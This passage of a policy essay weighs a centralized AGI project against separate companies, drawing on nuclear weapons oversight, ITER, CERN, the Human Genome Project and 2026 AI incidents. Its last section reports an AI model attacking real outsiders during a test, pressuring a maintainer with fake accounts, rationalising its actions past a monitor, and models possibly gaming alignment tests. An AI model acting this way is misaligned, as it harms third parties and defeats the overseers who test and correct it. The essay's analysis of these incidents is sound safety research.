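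The dispute has affected safety work. The board could not complete a review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons and a stray current could be dangerous. It also could not see many of the safety rules that the department was rewriting while production increased. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada nuclear site. *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (Arms Control Association, 2026) argues that a government effort called Project Velocity appears intended to weaken oversight of weapons production. The association is an advocacy group, but the board's own reports confirm the denials of access.

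The board can still publicize hazards. In the summer of 2026 it told Congress about a glove box fire at the Los Alamos plutonium plant, the fourth preventable one since 2023 (Horwath, 2026, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*). Most of the plant's glove boxes lacked the automatic fire suppression that the rules require, even though the first big fire at Rocky Flats had begun in a glove box nearly 70 years earlier. In September the board's staff described two near misses at an underground waste site in New Mexico (ExchangeMonitor, 2026, *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says*).

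### Safety rules rewritten in private

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to approve at least three experimental reactors, aiming for each to sustain a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. Private companies would build the reactors, but the department would regulate them in place of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Over the following autumn and winter, officials rewrote more than a dozen safety orders and shared them with the companies but not the public (Brumfiel 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, NPR).

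The officials cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. They dropped the requirement for a designated engineer to take responsibility for each critical safety system. They also replaced seven security directives, which ran to over 500 pages, with a single 23-page order that reduced detailed requirements for guarding nuclear material to bullet points. Here a government in a hurry relaxed its own rules against theft, whereas supporters of a central AGI project expect a government to protect model weights better than companies do.

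Some of the new rules were weaker as well as shorter, although the department said that safety was its top priority. The old order prohibited most discharges of radioactive material into public sewers, while the new one says only that operators should avoid them. Each company could also call on a team of officials who reported directly to the secretary and whose job was to speed up its application. The department published the orders a month after NPR revealed them.

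### Regulators of private companies

A supporter of state control could reply that private companies also capture their regulators. The Civil Aeronautics Board served the airlines it regulated, and the NRC gave the Davis-Besse plant top ratings while acid was eating through its reactor vessel. Recent changes to radiation rules allow a closer comparison, because the NRC and the Energy Department both moved to abandon the same principle within a year.

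ALARA is the principle of keeping radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. The NRC proposed dropping the principle because it can add cost and complexity without a measurable gain in safety. The legal dose limits would stay.

The NRC published a 180-page proposal, so outsiders could examine it before it took effect. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports several of their responses. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that a standard for radioactive emissions would rise from 10 millirem a year, about the dose from a chest X-ray, to 25. Kathryn Higley, who leads a radiation advisory council chartered by Congress, was concerned that the annual limit for workers would stay at 5,000 millirem, when the international recommendation is an average of 2,000. Until now, ALARA has helped keep typical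 doses far below the 5,000 limit.

The Energy Department began removing the principle of keeping radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) from its unpublished orders as early as August 2025, and the secretary approved the change in January 2026. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board asked for the secretary's memorandum and had still not received it in July 2026.

A self-regulating agency can be open when the law requires it. The Department of Energy's secrecy depended on the type of rule it was changing. By law it can revise its orders internally, but it must publish proposed changes to its regulations. In January 2026, as required, it published *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026), a plan to relax some worker safety standards for reactor testing.

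Dropping ALARA does not prove that industry had captured either agency. Katy Huff, a former head of the department's nuclear energy office, thinks officials have often applied the principle too strictly. Much of the pressure came from President Trump. The American Institute of Physics reports that he ordered the NRC to reconsider its reliance on ALARA, and that the commission proposed more than 20 other rules in response to the same executive order. He also fired Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman, in 2025. Separating the regulator from the builder gives the public a chance to object, but it does not protect the regulator from a president who wants the work to go faster.

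### What a central project would change

In a centralized AGI project, the government would run the programme and regulate it. A president who wanted faster progress could put pressure on both the managers and the regulators. The managers could also argue, as defenders of the weapons complex did in 1988, that strict regulation amounted to disarming in front of a rival.

Independent experts would also be harder to find. When there are several companies, a regulator can hire people from one to inspect another. It can also doubt a developer's claim that a safety test is impossible if a competitor already runs that test. After a merger, most people who understood the most advanced models would work for the project. In 1981, GAO found a similar weakness at the Energy Department, where safety staff lacked technical expertise and some of their reviews missed hazards.

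Secrecy would make outside regulation harder still. In 1981 GAO thought an outside regulator would be the surest way to make oversight of the weapons plants independent, but it did not recommend one, because of classified information and the difficulty of giving outsiders access. There would also be little time to correct a bad arrangement. About four decades passed between the AEC panel's warnings and the creation of the DNFSB, far longer than anyone's schedule for building AGI.

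Keeping the companies separate preserves these advantages only if a regulator has the legal power to inspect them and the staff to understand what they are doing. Without such a regulator, each company would write its own safety rules and judge whether it had followed them, much as the Energy Department did.

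## The record of multinational science projects

A government that both builds AGI and regulates it has the same conflict of interest that weakened oversight of the American weapons plants. If several governments shared the project, each could monitor the others. People who favour sharing usually cite civilian science. The mathematician Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, wants publicly funded frontier AI for researchers, and Coral, in *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, prefers the Human Genome Project to nuclear weapons programmes as a model. The fusion reactor ITER is a less encouraging precedent, but its members include the United States, China and Russia, rivals that a worldwide AGI project would also have to bring together.

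These projects provide evidence mainly about severe accidents and a project's ability to slow down or stop. All three produced open science without direct military value, so evidence on theft and abuse of power has to come from joint weapons programmes.

| | ITER | Large Hadron Collider (CERN) | Human Genome Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and six countries | Over 20 states, mostly European | Laboratories in six countries |
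| Decisions | Unanimous in practice | One vote per state, usually a simple majority | Funding agencies coordinate, with no treaty |
| Contributions | Mostly finished parts | Mostly cash | Each funder pays its own laboratories |
| Early cost estimate | €5 billion (2001) | 2.6 billion Swiss francs for the machine | $3 billion |
| Later cost | €23.3 billion for Europe's share alone | About 0.5 billion francs more by 2001 | $2.7 billion of US money (1991 prices) |
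| Planned date | 2016 | 2005 | 2005 |
| Actual or current date | 2034 | First collisions in 2009 | 2003 |

### ITER and national work-sharing

ITER, under construction in southern France, should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 to develop fusion together, but the members took two decades to settle who would take part and where to build. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the United States left in 1998 over the €10 billion price. The designers halved the cost, and the United States rejoined in 2003. The partners then spent 18 months deadlocked over the site.

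Europe pays 45.5% of ITER's construction costs and the other six members pay 9.1% each, according to Evroux (2026), in *Nuclear fusion*. Members contribute mostly in kind. Each has a "domestic agency" that orders parts from its own industry and ships them to France, so every member gains experience of building a fusion reactor. The central ITER Organization designs and assembles the machine.

A member earns a fixed credit for each part it supplies, whatever the part costs. If a hypothetical magnet carries a credit of €100 million but costs €250 million to make, the member pays the extra €150 million itself. This protects the other members from the overrun but not from delays, since they may have to wait for the magnet before installing their own parts. The central managers also have little money to redirect to stalled work.

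By 2013 the arrangement was failing. *Turmoil at ITER continues* (Physics Today) reports that an outside review warned the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". The reviewers wanted a new director-general and far fewer senior managers. Science (2014) described domestic agencies that bypassed the central managers and pressured them through national delegates to ITER's governing council. The council acted only when unanimous, and politics often influenced its votes.

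ITER's members also depended on each other to plan their own work. *GAO Completes ITER Review* (2014) reports that the estimated cost of the American share had grown by almost $3 billion since 2006 and its completion date had slipped by 20 years. GAO found that the Energy Department could not set a firm budget and schedule for the American share, partly because the international schedule was unreliable.

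Nobody publishes a reliable total cost for ITER. Director-General Pietro Barabaschi said in 2024 that the project's latest delay would add €5 billion, but he declined to give a total, citing the complexity of contributions in kind. Evroux's briefing for the European Parliament puts construction at €18 billion to €22 billion. Yet *Final Accounts 2025* (2026), from Fusion for Energy, the agency that supplies Europe's contribution, put Europe's share of construction alone at €23.3 billion. If the other members' parts cost as much per unit of credit, the whole machine would cost about €51 billion.

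Europe's share of ITER's construction cost comes to €16.0 billion in 2008 prices. EU governments approved about €6.6 billion in 2010, based on figures in Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns*. The overrun is roughly 140%, although the project now includes more work and more years. That is slightly worse than the average overrun for nuclear power plants, which a single company or government usually builds.

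ITER now plans to start research in 2034, reach full magnetic energy in 2036 and burn its intended fuel, deuterium and tritium, in 2039. ITER Organization's *Summary of Presentation by Pietro Barabaschi, ITER Director-General* (2024) attributes the delays to the pandemic, unprecedented components, poor quality and over-optimistic plans. Most of these problems could have delayed a national project too, but contributions in kind made them harder to manage. For example, Europe and South Korea separately make the vacuum vessel's nine sectors, which must fit together. ITER's Alain Becoulet cites the vessel as an example of late delivery.

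ITER has done better since. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of nine sector modules almost six months ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026), and by October Europe had finished its last vacuum vessel sector (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). The recovery suggests that a shared project can improve without changing its members, but the schedule it is measured against was drawn up only in 2024.

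### CERN and the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's member states have jointly run the laboratory near Geneva since 1954. Members contribute in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the council. Most decisions need only a simple majority, though the council tries to get close to unanimity. A single reluctant member therefore has less power to hold up a decision than it would at ITER.

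Cash also gives CERN's managers more control. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets, CERN ordered 1,232 main magnets from three companies. All three built CERN's design and used superconducting cable that CERN supplied. The United States and Japan contributed some magnets in kind, but CERN controlled most of the design and money. In 2007 one of the contributed magnets, built by the American laboratory Fermilab, broke in a pressure test because its designers had overlooked a basic force and several engineering reviews had missed the mistake.

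The collider still went over budget. In 2001 CERN's managers told the council that the machine would cost about 480 million francs more than the 2.6 billion the council had approved, an overrun of 18%. The members sent in outside reviewers, who criticized CERN's cost control, but did not raise their contributions to cover the overrun. Because its annual budget was fixed, CERN handled much of the overrun by postponing the start from 2005 to 2007. It also cut other research and borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank.

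CERN circulated the first beams in the Large Hadron Collider on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, during an electrical test, a faulty connection between two magnets failed. An arc punctured the vessel holding the liquid helium that cooled the magnets. About six tonnes of helium escaped, and the pressure pushed heavy magnets off their supports. Nobody was in the tunnel. CERN published a preliminary account of the cause within a month.

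Repairs to the LHC took more than a year and involved removing 53 magnets. Engineers added pressure-relief valves and a system to detect much smaller electrical faults. CERN restarted the collider in November 2009 but ran it at about half its design energy until 2013, because it did not trust the remaining connections. It then spent two years reinforcing them. For the first part of the lower-energy run, Fermilab's older collider was also looking for the Higgs boson, the LHC's best-known target. CERN still accepted the slower course, and it announced the discovery in 2012. The LHC's managers had the money and authority to slow down, and they risked losing only the discovery to their rival.

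CERN also had four decades of experience building accelerators and could reuse an existing tunnel, while ITER had to create an organization and a new kind of machine at the same time. Those advantages explain part of the difference, but the two projects still suggest that work-sharing and vetoes harm delivery more than having many members does.

### The Human Genome Project and its private rival

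The Human Genome Project (HGP) began in 1990 with the aim of reading the roughly three billion letters of human DNA within 15 years for $3 billion. It had no treaty and no council that could bind its members. American agencies and Britain's Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, funded most of the work, and 20 centres in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China divided the sequencing among themselves. They declared the sequence complete in April 2003, more than two years early, though it covered about 92% of the genome. The United States had spent $2.7 billion in 1991 prices. Another group of researchers filled nearly all the remaining gaps in 2022.

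The work of the Human Genome Project was unusually easy to share. Laboratories repeated one small task millions of times, using machines that kept getting cheaper. If one fell behind on its stretch of DNA, the others could carry on or take over its work. An AGI project could similarly divide safety tests or data collection, but the main training run of a frontier model would be harder to split among governments that did not trust each other.

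In 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to put new DNA sequences online, ideally within 24 hours. The agreement stopped laboratories from hoarding data and let scientists everywhere find errors and start using the results. It also helped a competitor. In May 1998 Craig Venter announced a company, soon called Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years for about $300 million. Celera could combine its own data with everything the public project released, and charge others for access to its database.

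The public side responded by speeding up. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding, and the project moved its target for a finished genome from 2005 to 2003 and added a rough draft as an interim goal. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000. The public draft had around 150,000 gaps, and the laboratories kept working until fewer than 400 remained.

Competition therefore produced the genome sequence sooner, but at first lowered its quality. That did little damage because scientists could correct a rough draft later. They might not be able to correct a rushed AGI. But the public project also limited what the private one could control. Heidi Williams found in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) that genes under Celera's restrictions attracted 20 to 30% less later research and product development. The restrictions ended once the public project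 had sequenced the same genes. This supports the view that most of the benefit of competition comes from having a second developer.

### A published review of a possible catastrophe

Before the LHC started, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or "strange" matter that converted ordinary matter on contact. CERN responded by publishing a safety study in 2003 and another, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* by John Ellis and colleagues, in June 2008.

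The main argument for the collider's safety was that the Earth has survived being hit by cosmic rays, fast particles from space, with energies as high as the LHC's or higher. Ellis and colleagues calculated that these collisions already amounted to the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The argument did not depend on knowing exactly what the collider would produce.

Critics had noticed a gap in that argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly through the Earth, whereas one made by two beams colliding head-on might move slowly enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. These stars have survived for very long periods, so the black holes either do not form or do no harm on any timescale that matters. Publishing the first argument had let critics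 find the gap, and answering them strengthened the case.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general objection in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculated risk is the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Experts make mistakes, so there might be a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the published figure, and making the original estimate more precise would barely change the total. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue that a tiny estimate deserves little trust if it rests on one argument, and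 more if several independent arguments support it. They did not conclude that the collider was dangerous.

A small probability of disaster can also be unacceptable when the stakes are high enough. CERN theorists had put the probability of a disaster at an American collider at no more than one in 50 million, a limit that the physicist Adrian Kent examined in 2004. With six billion people alive, that limit allowed for an average of 120 deaths, not counting future generations.

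Other critics complained that CERN had reviewed itself. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 report worked there. A committee of mostly outside scientists endorsed the report, but they belonged to the same field and advised CERN's council. CERN released the report less than three months before the collider's first beams. Opponents also could not easily go to court, because CERN, as an intergovernmental body, is immune from French and Swiss courts. An American judge dismissed one lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction. The treaty for a multinational AGI project could give it the same immunity unless its members decided otherwise.

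In *Might a Laboratory Experiment Destroy Planet Earth?* (2000), the physicist Francesco Calogero proposed that one team of experts assess the danger as objectively as it could, while a second tried its hardest to prove that the experiment was dangerous. An AGI project could copy that arrangement, pay the second team from outside its budget and publish both reports before committing to a training run. However, it would have no natural evidence of safety comparable to cosmic rays, so the arguments would be weaker, and the chance that they were wrong would matter more.

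### Joint weapons programmes

Under its founding convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results. No government would accept these terms for an AGI project if it expected a military advantage from AGI. Joint weapons programmes are therefore a better guide to how members would behave once secrets and power were at stake.

Work-sharing caused problems even in urgent defence projects. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter Typhoon and divided the work according to how many aircraft each promised to buy. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2011 that each aircraft would cost Britain 75% more than planned, and criticized slow decisions that needed the agreement of all four countries. On the A400M transport aircraft, European governments pressed Airbus to choose a new engine from a European consortium over a cheaper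 Canadian one. Problems with the engine's control software then contributed to years of delay.

France provides a rough comparison because it left the Typhoon group in 1985 and built the Rafale alone. The French demonstrator and a British-led forerunner of the Typhoon both first flew in the summer of 1986. The Rafale entered service in 2001 and the Typhoon in 2003. Avoiding partners may have saved France some time, but even with full control it took 15 years to get from a demonstrator to an aircraft in service, partly because defence budgets shrank after the Cold War.

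More partners also give spies more targets. In 2016 hackers stole about 30 gigabytes of data, including restricted information on the American-led F-35 fighter, from a small Australian subcontractor that had left default passwords in use. The Manhattan Project had a similar weakness because it was partly a joint programme. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with a British team, and the Americans relied on Britain's security clearance. A shared AGI project would be only as secure as its most careless member with access to the weights, unless it kept the weights at one site under one set of rules.

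Britain's part in the atomic bomb project is also the best test of whether a junior partner can restrain a senior one. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither country could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945 without serious debate. Despite the agreement, the United States ended most nuclear cooperation in 1946, after Congress passed a law restricting it. Many of the legislators who voted for the law did not know about the agreement. A formal veto was of little use to a partner that shared the same war aims and could not have built the bomb in time by itself.

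### Leaving and stopping

Members have left all kinds of joint projects, often for reasons unrelated to the work. Britain left Fusion for Energy in 2020 when it left the EU's nuclear community, and in 2023 it chose its own fusion strategy over rejoining. Switzerland also left in 2020 and came back in January 2026. Other members have stayed but paid less. France cut its 2024 payment for ITER from €126.6 million to €60 million, promising to make up the difference later, and the EU took €1.05 billion out of its ITER budget for 2023 to 2025.

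Expelling a member can be harder for a project than coping with one that leaves. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia had never been a full member. Russia still belongs to ITER despite EU sanctions, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) describes Europe's continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defences, but then had to find new manufacturers for hundreds of parts. Such dependence holds a project together, but it also protects a member that breaks the rules. A country leaving an AGI project might keep a copy of the model, whereas a country leaving ITER cannot take the reactor with it.

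Foreign partners can also make a project harder to cancel. In 1993 the US Congress abandoned the Superconducting Super Collider, a larger national rival to the LHC, after spending about $2 billion. That year the International Space Station survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote, and its supporters could argue that cancelling it would break promises to other countries. Germany tried to leave the Typhoon programme in 1992 but found it would have to compensate its partners. These disputes were about cost rather than safety, but pausing a multinational AGI project for safety reasons would break many of the same promises.

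ITER does have one strong external check. In early 2022 the French nuclear safety authority halted part of the reactor's assembly over concerns about radiation shielding. The authority belongs to the host state and does not answer to ITER's council, so it is more independent than the American weapons plants' safety board. It also has the power to stop work. A host country could regulate an AGI project in the same way, if the other members trusted that country not to use safety as an excuse to take control.

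The effect of a member's veto depends on whether work stops or continues when members disagree. ITER's council has still not formally approved the 2024 plan, according to the European Court of Auditors and Fusion for Energy's later accounts, but construction continues under it as a "working plan". The treaty expires in 2042, 17 years before the plan's final date. The council can extend it by only ten years, and the auditors warn that members might refuse. In an AGI project, any one member could use its veto to stop the work if the treaty required unanimous approval for each larger training run, or to keep the work going if the treaty required unanimous agreement to pause.

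## What AI companies and government AI programmes have done so far

Companies building frontier AI have had accidents and break-ins, and have sometimes stopped work, so a central project should be compared with that record. Most of the evidence dates from 2026. There is fairly good evidence on small accidents and pauses, less on theft and misuse, and almost none on abuse of power.

### A government test that reached real people

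On 28 July 2026 the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents working on a hacking exercise had targeted real people and organizations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorized action. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

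Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten, out of 43 attempts. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

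AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. A public body with nothing to sell and no competitor therefore created the conditions for the accident. It published an account within a week, whereas the secret weapons programmes hid their accidents for years or decades.

AISI then studied why the model had attacked. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, to keep it within the length the model can process. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, took the summary from just before the attack, inserted evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation. After about four such edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an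 attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the target was simulated, on evidence that did not support the claim. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident inside the company, because this kind of reasoning made the model's actions look acceptable.

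To see whether other models behaved the same way, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises and gave them to eight models.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
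| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that somebody was testing their alignment, so they may only have learned to recognize the test. GPT-5.5's score may also be too favorable, because its main stated reason for holding back was a practical obstacle that a more capable model might have overcome. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

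The table gives some support to having several developers, since AISI could compare their models on the same exercise. But models from both companies attacked outsiders, so having several developers did not prevent this behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards models too strongly for finishing tasks, though they lacked the training data to check. A government project that trained its models the same way would probably get the same behaviour.

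### Incidents that companies went looking for

Like AISI, Anthropic lost control of tests. It found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

How Anthropic found these cases matters for comparing safety records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It did not discover until August, while collecting material for an outside evaluator, that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

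A company would have reported three incidents if it had stopped after the first search, and none if it had never searched. Anthropic also admits to mistakes that outsiders could not have found. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment of its own risks, discusses several, including one occasion when unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources and another when Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour.

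The number of incidents a developer publishes therefore partly reflects its openness. At French nuclear plants, closer monitoring led operators to report more incidents. Anthropic's long list does not show that it is more dangerous than a developer with a short one. A classified AGI project might publish nothing, and its supporters could wrongly take the lack of reports as evidence of safety. Publication also lets legislators ask questions while the events are recent. In September, the president of the evaluation group METR testified to a US Senate subcommittee about AI agent incidents, including one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website for sharing models (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

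### Reviews by outsiders

METR is a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its early 2026 pilot review of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might go rogue, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. No law required the companies to give METR access, so its access has depended on terms they accept.

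METR has looked most closely at Anthropic. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the new rating as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

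This is only somewhat reassuring, because the models keep getting more capable. The review was also light, because its three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it removed nothing.

METR reached similar verdicts on the risk from AI that automates research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of the time were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this way, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the company's February report. The February report relied on a survey of too few people and counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed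 the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff company computers, office space and almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and it gave up any veto over their risk analysis, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*. Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

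In this case, competition limited what the public could learn about a risk. A merged Western project would still have foreign rivals to hide its methods from, though no domestic ones. It could also classify an evaluator's conclusions, whereas METR was free to publish its own.

Better access will solve only part of the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. Inspectors of a state project would face the same difficulty.

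### Theft

Two security failures became public in October 2026, and neither seems to have exposed model weights. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside security testing, which Cathedral denied.

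The other case involved an insider. On 9 October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested*. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

These cases show how somebody might get into a company, but they are poor evidence of how well the company would protect its weights against a foreign intelligence service. Cathedral is a start-up, and it entered business systems rather than the computers that hold the models. A skilled spy would also try to leave no trace, so the lack of known theft in these two cases is weak evidence about other cases.

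Anthropic itself does not consider its security good enough for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in November that the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment "than we had at that time". This supports Aschenbrenner's view that companies need help with security. It supports a merger less strongly, since an intelligence agency could help several separate companies. Government projects have had the same two weaknesses: a careless supplier for the F-35 and trusted insiders at Los Alamos.

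### Spread and misuse

A thief has less reason to steal a model if a similar one will soon be free to download. Developers of *open-weight* models publish their weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks, and the best American one was about six months behind.

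The gap may differ for dangerous skills. AISI reports on its home page that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. These figures compare publicly available models, so they understate the lead of a company with a stronger unreleased model.

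A central Western project could withhold its own models from the public, but Moonshot's would still be available. If open-weight models continued to trail closed ones by as much as they do now, withholding the project's models would delay misuse by months. The delay might be longer if open-weight developers depend on learning from the closed models they can use, because the project could cut off that access.

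Customers can also misuse a model whose weights are closed, so the developer has to screen what they do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, says that one of the company's classifiers, which are programs that check for dangerous requests or answers, had a gap in its coverage of chemical and biological weapons for eleven months before the company noticed. Anthropic discovered the gap in 2026 and revised its earlier risk rating. A government service open to millions of users could have a similar gap. A service for only a few thousand cleared researchers would have much less to screen, which is the main advantage of restricting access, whoever owns the model.

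### Pauses and promises

In the simplest race models, no company would slow down while its rivals kept going. In 2026 two of them did:

- OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on 18 August, according to Axios.
- OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.
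- Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

OpenAI's September pause followed an accident, while Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Companies can therefore stop both in an emergency and as a precaution. But each company chose how long to stop, and nobody outside the company could have made it wait longer.

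The promises behind such decisions have proved easy to change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics cited this in November, when the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. Anthropic then delayed its next model even though it had dropped the commitments. But a voluntary delay depends on the company's leaders continuing to want it, and a binding commitment matters most when they no longer do.

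Many people who build these systems say that competition makes it hard to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made a similar case in September. *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the same day, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already objected.

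Anthropic's delay is long by industry standards. Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits six weeks could lose much of its lead. Yet the delay may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of the delay and of *waiting periods*, during which a company is not allowed to use a new model to speed up its own research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days.

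| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
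| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

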